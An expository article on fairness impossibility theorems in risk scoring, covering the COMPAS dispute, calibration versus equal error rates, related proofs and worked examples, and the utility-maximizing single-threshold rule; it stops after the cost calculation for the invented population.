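# Fairness impossibility theorems and the utility-maximizing threshold rule in algorithmic decisions

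## Risk scores, thresholds and the COMPAS dispute

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated predictions and decisions treat different groups of people. Much of it concerns risk scores, which estimate a person's probability of some outcome, such as defaulting on a loan or committing another crime. Institutions often turn a score into a decision with a threshold rule, which flags everyone whose risk is at or above a cutoff. Researchers have proposed many formal criteria for judging whether such a rule is fair between groups. They have also proved impossibility theorems, which show that when the outcome is more common in one group than in another, no score can meet several of the most natural criteria at once, except in special cases. One response is to stop choosing between the criteria and adopt the rule that maximizes expected utility, meaning the one expected to do the most good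 on balance.

The debate took its present shape in 2016, in a dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), software that the company Northpointe sold to courts and prison services across the United States. COMPAS uses 137 items from a defendant's answers and criminal record, not including race, to produce scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

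### Two readings of the Broward County data

ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a news investigation published in May 2016, claimed that the COMPAS software was biased against Black people. The reporters obtained the scores of Broward County defendants from 2013 and 2014 and searched court and jail records for new arrests over the following two years. A companion article on method, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gives the counts. It treats any score of 5 or more as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

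| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Higher score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Higher score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, among everyone | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51% | 966 / 2,454 = 39% |
| Higher score, among everyone | 2,174 / 3,696 = 59% | 854 / 2,454 = 35% |
| Higher score, among those with no new arrest | 805 / 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.5% |
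| Low score, among those with a new arrest | 532 / 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 / 966 = 47.7% |
| New arrest, among those with a higher score | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 / 854 = 59.1% |

ProPublica based its case on two error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk.

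Northpointe pointed to the last line, which shows that about six in ten people with a higher score had a new arrest, whichever group they belonged to. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company, later renamed equivant, maintained that its scales were equally accurate for Black and white defendants. It did not deny the gap in errors, but argued that unbiased scoring will produce such a gap whenever two groups have different distributions of scores.

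Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminologists with no stake in the product, reached a similar conclusion in September 2016. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, they measured how often people in each risk category had a new arrest, using 5,278 of the same defendants. The rates were 29 percent for white and 35 percent for Black defendants in the low category, 53 and 56 percent in the medium category, and 73 and 75 percent in the high category. The largest gap, in the low category, runs against ProPublica's thesis, since Black defendants labeled low risk were rearrested more often than white defendants with the same label. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) later compared defendants with the same individual score and found a closer match. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, they reported that 60 percent of white and 61 percent of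 Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

Both sides calculated correctly but used different denominators. ProPublica grouped people by whether they went on to reoffend and checked how the software had labelled them, whereas Northpointe and Flores and colleagues grouped people by label and checked how many went on to reoffend. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. A judge knows the score but not the future, and so wants to know how often people with that score reoffend. A defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care how often such people are wrongly labelled high risk.

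The two questions are easy to confuse, and ProPublica did so in the same reply when it wrote that 45 percent of Black higher-risk defendants were misclassified, against 23 percent of white ones. Those are the shares of people *without a new arrest* who had a higher score. Among people with a higher score, 37 percent of Black and 41 percent of white defendants had no new arrest, so the rate ProPublica's wording describes was slightly higher for white defendants.

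The two sides' regressions differ in the same way as their simple percentages. ProPublica predicted the score from race, controlling for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests, and found Black defendants 45 percent more likely to get a higher score. Flores and colleagues thought this was backwards, since the score comes before the arrest. They predicted later arrest from the score and found that race added no statistically significant predictive power. Neither result refutes the other, because ProPublica's model conditions on the outcome and Flores and colleagues' model conditions on the score.

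Some of the surrounding objections are weaker than the main claims. Flores and colleagues argued that ProPublica had discredited its own finding by merging three risk categories into two. Their recount with the same grouping gives a higher-risk label to 42 percent of Black and 22 percent of white defendants with no new arrest. When they count only "high" scores, the figures are 14 and 5 percent, so the gap is proportionally wider, as ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also observed. ProPublica concluded from a separate survival analysis that a high score meant something different for Black and white defendants. Flores and colleagues rightly called the evidence for this weak, since it was an interaction with a p-value of about 0.057 in a sample of more than 10,000 people.

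A flaw in the data affects one side's numbers more than the other's. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's two-year file contains too many recidivists because it lacks a cutoff on the screening date. Applying the cutoff lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The error rates hardly change, but the share of higher-risk defendants with a new arrest falls. If the error rates did not change at all, that share would drop from 61 to about 52 percent for all defendants. The figure of "six in ten" is therefore probably too high.

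### Terms

A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the predicted outcome occurs. In the table above, the base rates are 51 and 39 percent. The label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. In Broward County, the label was a new arrest within two years, an imperfect proxy for the reoffending that a court cares about.

Once a cutoff divides people into flagged and unflagged, each person falls into one of the four cells of the confusion table. True positives (TP) are flagged people for whom the outcome would occur, and false positives (FP) are flagged people for whom it would not. False negatives (FN) are unflagged people for whom the outcome would occur, and true negatives (TN) are unflagged people for whom it would not. Most fairness criteria require some ratio of these cell counts to be equal across groups.

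| Quantity | Formula | Criterion if equal across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | Demographic parity, or statistical parity |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Predictive equality |
| False positive rate and false negative rate | FP / (FP + TN) and FN / (FN + TP) | Error-rate parity, or equalized odds |
| Share of flagged people who have the outcome | TP / (TP + FP) | Predictive parity |

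ProPublica complained that COMPAS lacked error-rate parity, and Northpointe defended it on the grounds that it had predictive parity. Demographic parity played little part in the dispute. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers demographic parity natural in hiring or admissions, where an institution may want or have to take equal proportions from each group, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

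Calibration differs from all of these because it applies to the score itself, before anyone picks a cutoff. A score is calibrated when people with a given score have the outcome at the rate the score states, in every group:

Pr(outcome | score = s, group = g) = s, for every s and every g.

Calibration in the strict sense means, for example, that in each group 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. Chouldechova, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues, use the word for a slightly weaker condition, that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group, whatever that rate is. Only the weaker condition makes sense for COMPAS, because its scores of 1 to 10 are ranks rather than probabilities. Flores and colleagues tested for this condition, and Chouldechova also found in her own analysis of the Broward data that COMPAS approximately meets it. Corbett-Davies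 and colleagues note that some writers call calibration "predictive parity".

### An invented population

An invented population avoids the complications of real data, such as noisy records, coarse categories and doubts about who ended up in the sample. Suppose there are two groups, A and B, of 1,000 defendants each, and that a court knows every defendant's true probability of reoffending if released, which takes one of three values. The court detains everyone whose risk is 0.5 or above, regardless of group. To keep the counts in whole numbers, suppose also that the share of defendants at each risk level who would reoffend exactly equals that risk.

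| Risk | People in A | Would reoffend | People in B | Would reoffend | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 500 | 50 | Release |
| 0.3 | 300 | 90 | 300 | 90 | Release |
| 0.6 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 120 | Detain |
| Total | 1,000 | 410 | 1,000 | 260 | |

The score is calibrated by construction. The confusion table and the rates follow directly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
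| True positives (detained, would reoffend) | 300 | 120 |
| False positives (detained, would not) | 500 − 300 = 200 | 200 − 120 = 80 |
| False negatives (released, would reoffend) | 20 + 90 = 110 | 50 + 90 = 140 |
| True negatives (released, would not) | 180 + 210 = 390 | 450 + 210 = 660 |
| Base rate | 410 / 1,000 = 41% | 260 / 1,000 = 26% |
| Share detained | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
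| Would reoffend, among the detained | 300 / 500 = 60% | 120 / 200 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 200 / 590 = 33.9% | 80 / 740 = 10.8% |
| False negative rate | 110 / 410 = 26.8% | 140 / 260 = 53.8% |

This example repeats the Broward pattern. In both groups, 60 percent of detained people would have reoffended. But a member of A who would not have reoffended is about three times as likely to be detained as such a member of B, while more than half of B's would-be reoffenders are released. The gap comes from how risk is distributed within each group, not from prejudice or bad measurement, because the court applies one cutoff to everybody and the example assumes the risks are correct. Every detained person has a risk of 0.6, so every hundred detentions produce forty false positives in either group, but A has 500 people at that level and B has 200. A's false positives are also a share of a smaller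 pool, 590 people who would not reoffend compared with 740 in B.

The same population shows why calibration and predictive parity are separate conditions, a point Chouldechova makes in general terms. If the court lowers the cutoff to 0.3, it detains 800 people in A, of whom 390 would reoffend (49 percent), and 500 in B, of whom 210 would (42 percent). The scores and their calibration are unchanged, but predictive parity no longer holds because most of the flagged people in A score 0.6 and most of those in B score 0.3. Predictive parity held at the 0.5 cutoff only because everyone above it had the same risk.

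A calibrated risk score can also leave out relevant information about individuals. Suppose the court gave everyone in B the group's average risk, 0.26, as their score. That score would still be calibrated, since 26 percent of the people who received it would reoffend. But at a cutoff of 0.5, the court would detain nobody from B, including the 200 people whose true risk is 0.6. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a malicious official who does much the same on purpose, discarding information about a favoured group so that all its members score below a neutral-looking threshold. COMPAS was roughly calibrated, but that does not prove that its developers used the available information honestly.

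### From conflicting criteria to utility

Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect rule with predictive parity must have unequal false positive rates or unequal false negative rates. Better engineering therefore would not have settled the argument between ProPublica and Northpointe. Someone has to decide which criterion to give up, and the criteria themselves provide no basis for that choice.

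Corbett-Davies and colleagues proposed starting from the purpose of the decision. Detention prevents some crimes and has social and economic costs. They expressed the burden of detaining one person in units of crime prevented and looked for the rule with the largest net benefit. Fairness criteria can then be added as constraints on that rule, and they estimated how much these constraints would reduce public safety in Broward County. Using this approach to choose between conflicting fairness criteria requires someone to decide what counts as a benefit, to whom, and how much it is worth. It is not obvious that anyone can do so without already having taken a side on what is fair.

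## Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that the conflict exists for risk scores. Chouldechova derived an equation that shows it for the yes-or-no decisions that a cutoff produces. Both results hold however the scores are produced, so they apply to a judge's private estimates as much as to software.

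### The theorem about scores

Call the people for whom the outcome would occur positives, and everyone else negatives. Kleinberg and colleagues consider three conditions on a score:

- Calibration within groups, in the strict sense defined earlier.
- Balance for the negative class: negatives have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: positives have the same average score in both groups.

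The balance conditions extend equal error rates to scores without a cutoff. If the only possible scores were 0 and 1, the average score of negatives would be the false positive rate, and the average score of positives would be one minus the false negative rate.

The proof starts from calibration. Suppose n members of a group have score s. Their scores add up to ns, and calibration makes ns of them positives. Adding up over all scores, the group's total score equals its number of positives, so its average score equals its base rate, p. That average also splits into two parts. A share p of the group are positives, with an average score of y, and a share 1 − p are negatives, with an average score of x. Therefore

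p = yp + x(1 − p), or, rearranged, x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p).

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of the outcome in the group. Balance requires x and y to be the same in groups A and B, so subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

0 = (1 − y) × (odds in A − odds in B).

Either the odds are equal, and so the base rates are too, or y = 1. If y = 1, every positive has a score of 1, because y is the positives' average score and no score exceeds 1. The equation for x then gives x = 0, so every negative has a score of 0 and prediction is perfect.

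In the invented population from the previous section, base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, so at least one balance condition has to fail, and in this case both do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Total score, and number of positives | 410 | 260 |
| Average score of positives (y) | 209 / 410 = 0.510 | 104 / 260 = 0.400 |
| Average score of negatives (x) | 201 / 590 = 0.341 | 156 / 740 = 0.211 |
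| (1 − y) × p/(1 − p) | 0.490 × 0.695 = 0.341 | 0.600 × 0.351 = 0.211 |

Better prediction would shrink the gap but not close it. If a sharper calibrated score averaged 0.8 for positives in both groups, it would average 0.139 for negatives in A and 0.070 for negatives in B. The ratio would still be about two, because the odds of being positive in A are 1.98 times the odds in B.

Hiding group membership from the score or adding randomness does not remove the conflict, because the proof allows for both. It also matters little that COMPAS scores are ranks rather than probabilities. If people with the same rank reoffend equally often in both groups, each rank can be replaced with that shared rate, and the theorem applies to the resulting scores.

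If base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the common base rate, but that score doesn't distinguish between people. Whether a more informative score also meets them depends on the data. Kleinberg and colleagues show that determining whether one exists is NP-complete (no known method is fast in every case) when everyone with the same recorded features must get the same score.

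They also prove an approximate version. Suppose each of the three conditions holds to within a factor of 1 ± ε. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or positives have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

With a tolerance of 1 percent, f is 0.105. Broward's base rates differ by 12 points, so a score that met the conditions there within this tolerance would have to give people who are later arrested an average score of almost 0.9. With a tolerance of 5 percent, f rises to 0.318, and the theorem does not constrain scores in Broward.

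That bound is loose, however. When calibration holds exactly, the equation for x gives a much tighter one. Let A be the group with the higher base rate and r the ratio of its odds to B's. If x may be at most 1 + ε times as high in A as in B, then (1 − y in A) × r ≤ (1 + ε)(1 − y in B). If the same limit applies to y, the right-hand side is at most ε + (1 − y in A). Combining the two,

1 − y in A ≤ ε/(r − 1).

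In the invented population, r − 1 is 0.98. For a calibrated score to come within 5 percent of balance, A's positives would therefore need to average about 0.95, but they actually average 0.51.

### The equation for decisions

Chouldechova starts from the confusion table rather than from average scores. Write PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people who have the outcome. In a group of N people, pN are positives, and a rule flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the number of negatives, (1 − p)N, gives

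FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

In group A of the invented population, this is 0.695 × 0.667 × 0.732 = 0.339. In group B it is 0.351 × 0.667 × 0.462 = 0.108. Both match the rates counted directly from the table.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates must be proportional to their base-rate odds. Predictive parity and error-rate parity therefore generally conflict when base rates differ. The main exception is a rule that produces no false positives in either group, so that PPV is 1 and the false positive rate is 0 in both, whatever the base rates. Such a rule doesn't have to predict perfectly, since it could still miss half the positives in each group.

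The equation also splits an observed gap into factors. In Broward County, the false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. That ratio is the product of three others: 1.63 for the odds of a new arrest, 0.85 for the slightly better predictive value of a higher score among Black defendants, and 1.38 for the larger share of Black defendants who were arrested again whom the score had flagged. Northpointe was right that a gap was unavoidable if higher scores had the same predictive value in both groups. But the base rates alone did not determine its size, because a different cutoff would have changed the other two factors.

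Replacing one of these criteria with demographic parity does not remove the conflict. A rule with the same error rates in both groups flags a share (1 − FNR) × p + FPR × (1 − p) of each group, where p is that group's base rate. If the base rates differ, these shares are equal only when 1 − FNR equals FPR, which means the rule flags positives and negatives at the same rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves a similar result for a model's input data. When base rates differ, removing all information about group membership from the data, both overall and within each outcome class, leaves no predictive signal.

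Chouldechova's equation applies to any yes-or-no rule, including one that isn't based on a score, but it concerns predictive parity, which a calibrated score can lack at a given cutoff. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns average scores, not the error rates of decisions. So neither result rules out a calibrated score that leads to decisions with equal error rates.

### Withholding scores at random

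Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) asked in *On Fairness and Calibration* what remains possible if scores stay calibrated and only one kind of error has to match. They plot each group's average score for negatives, x, against the average shortfall for its positives, 1 − y. By the equation for x, a group's calibrated scores all lie on a straight line through the origin, with a slope that depends on the base rate. Two groups with different base rates have different lines that meet only at the origin, so both kinds of error match only when prediction is perfect. Matching one kind is easier because it only requires a point on each line with the same x or the same 1 − y.

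If nobody can improve the score for the group with the larger error, the only way to equalize the errors is to make the other group's score less accurate. The method does this by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate, which preserves calibration and moves the group along its line, away from the origin. Suppose better data lowered the average score of A's negatives to 0.235. The court could match this by giving a random half of the people in B a score of 0.26, B's base rate, which would raise the average for B's negatives from 0.211 to 0.235. Because 0.26 is below the cutoff of 0.5, the court would then release everyone in that half, whatever their true risk.

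Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method satisfies both requirements with less error, but they are plainly unhappy with the result. The method helps nobody in the group with the larger error, and it treats people in the other group differently at random. Equalizing one error also widens the gap in the other, as happened when they matched the average shortfall for men and women in a dataset on incomes above $50,000.

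Sometimes the method cannot work, because the least informative calibrated score for a group gives everyone the group's base rate. It fails for the invented population as it stands. B's negatives would need an average score of 0.341, but the least informative calibrated score gives them only 0.26. Matching the positives also fails, though narrowly, because A's positives would have to come down to B's average of 0.400 and cannot go below A's base rate of 0.41. Pleiss and colleagues found the same obstacle when they tried to equalize the average scores of COMPAS defendants who did not reoffend. They recommend collecting better data on Black defendants instead.

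### Calibrated scores with balanced decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, studied the case that neither impossibility result covers, where the score must be calibrated and the decisions must have equal error rates, with the same cutoff for both groups. A calibrated score with cutoff c can produce a set of decisions exactly when, in each group, the share of flagged people who have the outcome is at least c and the share of unflagged people who have it is below c. The condition is necessary because flagged people all score at least c, so their average score is at least c, and calibration makes that average equal their rate of the outcome. It is sufficient because giving everyone flagged in a group the flagged people's rate of the outcome as a score, and doing the same for the unflagged, produces a calibrated score that yields those decisions. The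 remaining step is to find decisions with equal error rates that meet the condition.

In the invented population, where the cutoff is 0.5, the only such decision is to detain nobody. No one in A has a risk above 0.6, so A's true positive rate is at most 2.16 times its false positive rate. If B has the same rates, at most 43 percent of the people detained in B would reoffend, which is below the cutoff.

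A court with a cutoff of 0.4 could satisfy both conditions. It would leave the decisions in A as they are and detain about 441 people in B instead of 200. Of the 441, 193 would have a risk of 0.6 and 248 a risk of 0.3. All of them would get a score of 0.431, which is calibrated, and the error rates in B would match those in A. But a court that knew the individual risks would release the 248, since 0.3 is below its cutoff. The method works here by pooling people so that the court cannot tell them apart. Reich and Vijaykumar similarly describe their score as a "mean-preserving contraction" of the most accurate one.

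The loss can be smaller on real data. They report that their method removes the error gaps in the Broward data while keeping the scores calibrated. This does not contradict Pleiss and colleagues, who tried to equalize average scores rather than decisions. They also simulated lending using a national household survey, equalizing only the approval rate among applicants able to pay their bills. The lender initially approved 79.5 percent of these applicants with more education and 66.1 percent of those with less. After the change, it approved 72.7 percent of both groups, and its expected loss rose from 0.517 to 0.532, or about 3 percent. Also requiring calibration did not increase that loss.

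Predictive parity is still lost, as Chouldechova's equation implies. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) instead gives a method for turning calibrated scores into decisions that keep predictive parity but let error rates differ between groups. If the scores are slightly miscalibrated, the gap in predictive value between groups is at most twice the largest calibration error.

### Small differences between groups

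Few institutions need two rates to match exactly. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that a difference of 2, 5 or 10 percentage points may be acceptable, and that the impossibility then largely disappears. They varied each rate in steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that are possible for some pair of base rates. Exact equality leaves 3,640 combinations, and a tolerance of 10 points leaves 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many solutions when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

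They also give a formula for the case in which accuracy replaces PPV. With a tolerance of γ and a base-rate gap of g, the feasible share of all pairs of error rates is 4γ/g − 4γ²/g², or 89 percent for a gap of 15 points and a tolerance of 5 points. This result is weak evidence about the original conflict, because equal accuracy is much easier to achieve than predictive parity. For example, if the false positive and false negative rates are both 20 percent in each group, accuracy is 80 percent in each, whatever the base rates.

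The experiments cover 16 prediction tasks in five datasets. For each task, Bell and colleagues asked whether some set of k people would satisfy the constraints on all three rates if 30 percent of those selected were false positives. Some of the results:

| Task and groups | Base rates | Sizes of k that work, as a share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, women and men | 44.3% and 48.7% | All |
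| Ukrainian mathematics test, rural and urban | 39.9% and 28.1% | 5 to 90% |
| Ukrainian language test, women and men | 4.3% and 10.7% | None |
| Ukrainian test in German, rural and urban | 27.0% and 8.6% | None |
| Diabetes risk, women and men | 90.1% and 44.8% | 5 to 10% |

The language test has no solution, even though its gap in percentage points is smaller than that of the mathematics test. This may be because Chouldechova's equation contains the odds rather than the base rates, and the odds differ by a factor of 2.7 in language and 1.7 in mathematics.

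These experiments show less than the paper's title suggests. The program selects people from records that already include their outcomes, so a solution shows only that a suitable set of people exists, not that a model could find it from what is known beforehand. Bell and colleagues argue that a model could identify the set by each person's position in the file. That is true, but position in the file doesn't help predict anything about new people.

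In the invented population, where the court knows only the risks, it can stay within a tolerance of 5 points if it detains, by lottery, 180 of the 500 people in A with a risk of 0.6 and 135 of the 200 in B. The false positive rates are then 12.2 and 7.3 percent, the false negative rates are 73.7 and 68.8 percent, and PPV is 60 percent in both groups. But the court releases 385 people who have the same risk as those it detains, and a person with a risk of 0.6 is almost twice as likely to be detained in B as in A. Under any rule within these tolerances, the court detains at most 37 percent of A's would-be reoffenders, compared with 73 percent under the single cutoff.

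### Accuracy and behaviour

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how large the violations must be in total. Their result requires only that the score be calibrated for the population as a whole. They add up the group differences in average score among positives, the same differences among negatives, and the miscalibration between groups, giving more weight to outcomes and scores that are common and that both groups share. The sum always equals

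mean squared error × (A's share of positives − A's share of negatives).

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is counted as 1 or 0. In the invented population it is 0.1785. Group A makes up 61.2 percent of positives and 44.4 percent of negatives, a difference of 0.168, so miscalibration and the gaps among positives and negatives contribute a total of 0.1785 × 0.168 = 0.030. Miscalibration contributes nothing, the gap among positives contributes 0.009, and the gap among negatives contributes 0.021.

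The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows from the identity because the total is zero only if the score is perfect or the base rates are equal. The identity also implies that an intervention that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move the total from one kind of violation to another, while one that reduces accuracy, such as withholding scores at random, increases the total. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements. This is true for their total, but violations in opposite directions cancel within it, so the total can be small even when individual violations are large. The conflict also depends partly on the outcome being yes or no. For numerical outcomes, Elzayn and Goldin construct an imperfect predictor that is both calibrated and balanced even though the groups have different average outcomes.

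All of these results assume fixed base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) drops that assumption and lets people choose whether to comply with a rule, knowing how the institution will classify them and what the consequences will be. The institution first equalizes the error rates by randomizing some classifications. It then adjusts the fine or sentence attached to a classification, separately for each group, until both groups comply equally often. With equal base rates, predictive parity and error-rate parity both hold. However, two people with the same classification may face different penalties because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty show that equal penalties are sometimes compatible with the other criteria, but not in general. The approach also assumes that the penalty affects behaviour, which may be reasonable for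 tax compliance but much less so for the risk of a disease.

### What the theorems leave out

Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not mean to recommend how to settle a conflict between the criteria. One of their examples is a test that estimates whether someone carries a disease more common among women than men. Unless the test is perfect, its estimates must be skewed for at least one sex, or healthy people of one sex must score higher on average than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex must score higher on average than carriers of the other. A bail court faces the same three options. A false positive may lead to a second test for a patient or weeks in jail for a defendant, but the algebra is the same because it includes no harms or benefits.

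Chouldechova takes a step towards including them. If a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a penalty, the expected difference in penalty between non-reoffenders in two groups is that amount multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the label adds six months of detention, a member of A who would not reoffend could expect about 1.4 months more than a member of B who would not reoffend. Whether that is worse than releasing more people who go on to reoffend depends on how much each error matters. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false positive, but both proofs hold whatever the ratio is.

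*Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that utility-based fairness criteria are also incompatible when they normalize utility in different ways, so stating the criteria in terms of utility does not by itself remove the conflict.

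## The rule that maximizes utility: one threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and colleagues weighed the harms and benefits of a court's decisions about whom to detain before trial, and derived the rule with the largest net benefit. Harms and benefits are not part of the impossibility theorems.

### Immediate utility

Let Y equal 1 for a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released, and 0 for any other defendant. Let X be everything the court can observe about a defendant, and d(X) the probability that the court detains someone with those features. Under a rule without a lottery, d(X) is always 0 or 1. The constant c, which lies between 0 and 1, is the cost of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented. If c is 0.5, the court should be willing to detain two people to prevent one crime, but not three. The immediate utility of a rule is then

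u(d, c) = E[Y d(X) − c d(X)],

where E is an average over all defendants. The first term counts the crimes that detention prevents, and the second counts its costs. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call this utility immediate because it leaves out long-term and systemic effects.

The court does not know Y when it decides, but among people with the same features the average of Y is their risk, p. Replacing Y with p gives

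u(d, c) = E[d(X)(p − c)].

Each defendant now contributes d(X)(p − c), regardless of how the court treats anyone else. The court maximizes this contribution by detaining the person for certain when p is above c and releasing them for certain when p is below c. At p = c, the choice makes no difference. Detaining exactly when p is at least c therefore maximizes utility.

The cutoff does not depend on group membership, which can affect a decision only through p, if it helps to predict crime. But the cutoff is the same for everyone only because c, the cost of detention, is the same for everyone. If c varied from person to person, the same derivation would give each person a cutoff equal to their own c. Using a uniform c is a value judgement that the mathematics neither supports nor contradicts.

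### From costs to a cutoff

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give a more general form. Let v(1) be the net benefit of flagging someone for whom the outcome would occur, compared with not flagging them, and v(0) the net benefit of flagging someone for whom it would not. Usually v(0) is negative. The expected benefit of flagging a person with risk p is

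p × v(1) + (1 − p) × v(0),

which is positive when

p > v(0) / (v(0) − v(1)).

When v(0) is negative, the right-hand side is the loss from a wrong flag divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a correct flag. In the detention problem, v(1) = 1 − c and v(0) = −c, so the cutoff is again c.

Their main example is screening for diabetes. Every test carries a burden of money, time and discomfort, but only patients who have diabetes gain the benefit of early treatment. The risk cutoff is the burden of the test divided by the benefit of treatment. If the benefit is 50 times the burden, doctors should screen everyone with a risk of at least 2 percent.

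The cutoff can also be written as 1/(1 + k), where a false negative is k times as bad as a false positive. Chouldechova cites estimates of k from 2.6 to more than 15, which give cutoffs from 28 percent down to 6 percent or less. In the invented population, a cutoff of 28 percent would mean detaining 1,300 of the 2,000 defendants, and 6 percent would mean detaining all of them. The derivation determines the form of the rule, but the number of people in jail depends almost entirely on the value someone chooses for k.

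A court might prefer to fix the share of defendants it detains. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for every c there is a share at which the rule that maximizes safety also maximizes utility. The lowest-risk person detained under that rule has a risk of exactly c. A county that detains the riskiest 30 percent of defendants has therefore chosen a value for c, the weight given to the harm of detention, even if nobody there has discussed it.

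### Separate cutoffs under a fairness constraint

Suppose the court must also satisfy a fairness criterion. Many rules will satisfy it, including detaining nobody, so the court still has to choose among them. In the main theorem of their 2017 paper, Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that under demographic parity or predictive equality, the rule with the highest immediate utility is a threshold rule with a separate cutoff for each group. For example, the court might detain Black defendants with a risk of at least 0.2 and white defendants with a risk of at least 0.1. The two criteria generally lead to different pairs of cutoffs.

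The theorem assumes that risk varies continuously, with some people at every level and no cluster of people who share exactly the same risk. A court can then always meet the required rate by moving a cutoff. When many people have the same risk, as in the invented population, the court may have to choose at random among those at the cutoff.

Under demographic parity, the court must detain the same share of each group. The court then prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest people in each group, up to that share. Since the groups have different distributions of risk, their cutoffs generally differ.

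The proof for predictive equality is harder, because exchanging one detainee for another can change the false positive rate. It starts from a rule that satisfies the criterion but is not a threshold rule in some group, so that the court detains some lower-risk people there while releasing some higher-risk ones. It then constructs a better rule with the same false positive rate. Suppose the court releases 20 detainees with a risk of 0.3. Of these, 14 would not have reoffended, so there are 14 fewer false positives. People with a risk of 0.6 produce only 0.4 false positives each, so the court can detain 35 of them and return to the original false positive rate. The court now detains 15 more people with the same number of false positives, so the number of true positives rises by 15. The swap therefore raises utility by 15 × (1 − c), which is positive for any c below 1. Such a swap is possible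 unless the rule is a threshold rule in every group, so the best rule must be one.

The same argument works if the criterion allows the false positive rates to differ by a fixed amount, since the swap does not change any group's rate. The theorem also covers conditional demographic parity, which requires equal detention rates only among people who match on some factor considered legitimate, such as the number of prior convictions. The cutoffs then depend on both the group and that factor.

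How far apart the cutoffs lie depends on the size of the groups. Under demographic parity, raising the common detention rate slightly adds people at each group's cutoff, and each of them is worth t − c, where t is that cutoff. At the best rate these gains and losses cancel:

n(A) × (t(A) − c) + n(B) × (t(B) − c) = 0,

where n is the number of people in a group. The average cutoff, weighted by group size, is therefore c. Under predictive equality, a person at the cutoff adds 1 − t false positives, so (t − c)/(1 − t) replaces t − c, and each group's weight is the number of its members who would not reoffend. Under either criterion, unless the cutoffs coincide, one lies above c and the other below it. The court releases some people in one group whom it would detain if it considered only their risk, and does the reverse in the other. The larger group's cutoff tends to stay closer to c.

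Corbett-Davies and colleagues stress that a court with separate cutoffs for each race can release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. They expect American courts to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard of constitutional review, to such a racial classification. A single cutoff avoids this problem and also meets a common idea of equality, that everyone should face the same standard.

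### What the constraints cost the invented population

In the invented population, 500 people in A and 200 in B have a risk of 0.6, and everyone else has a risk of 0.3 or 0.1. If c is 0.5, detaining someone with a risk of 0.6 yields 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 units of utility, where one unit is worth one crime prevented. Detaining someone with a risk of 0.3 loses 0.2 units. Under the single cutoff, the court detains the 700 people with a risk of 0.6, for a total of 70 units, which is 420 for the crimes prevented minus 350 for the detentions.

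To equalize the false positive rates, the court has to lower A's rate of 33.9 percent, raise B's rate of 10.8 percent, or do both. Lowering A's rate to B's yields the most utility here. It allows 0.108 × 590 = 64 false positives in A. At 0.4 false positives per detainee, the court can detain about 160 of A's 500 high-risk people, chosen at random. Group A then contributes 16 units and B still contributes 20, for a total of about 36.

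The same kind of calculation gives the best rule for the other criteria.

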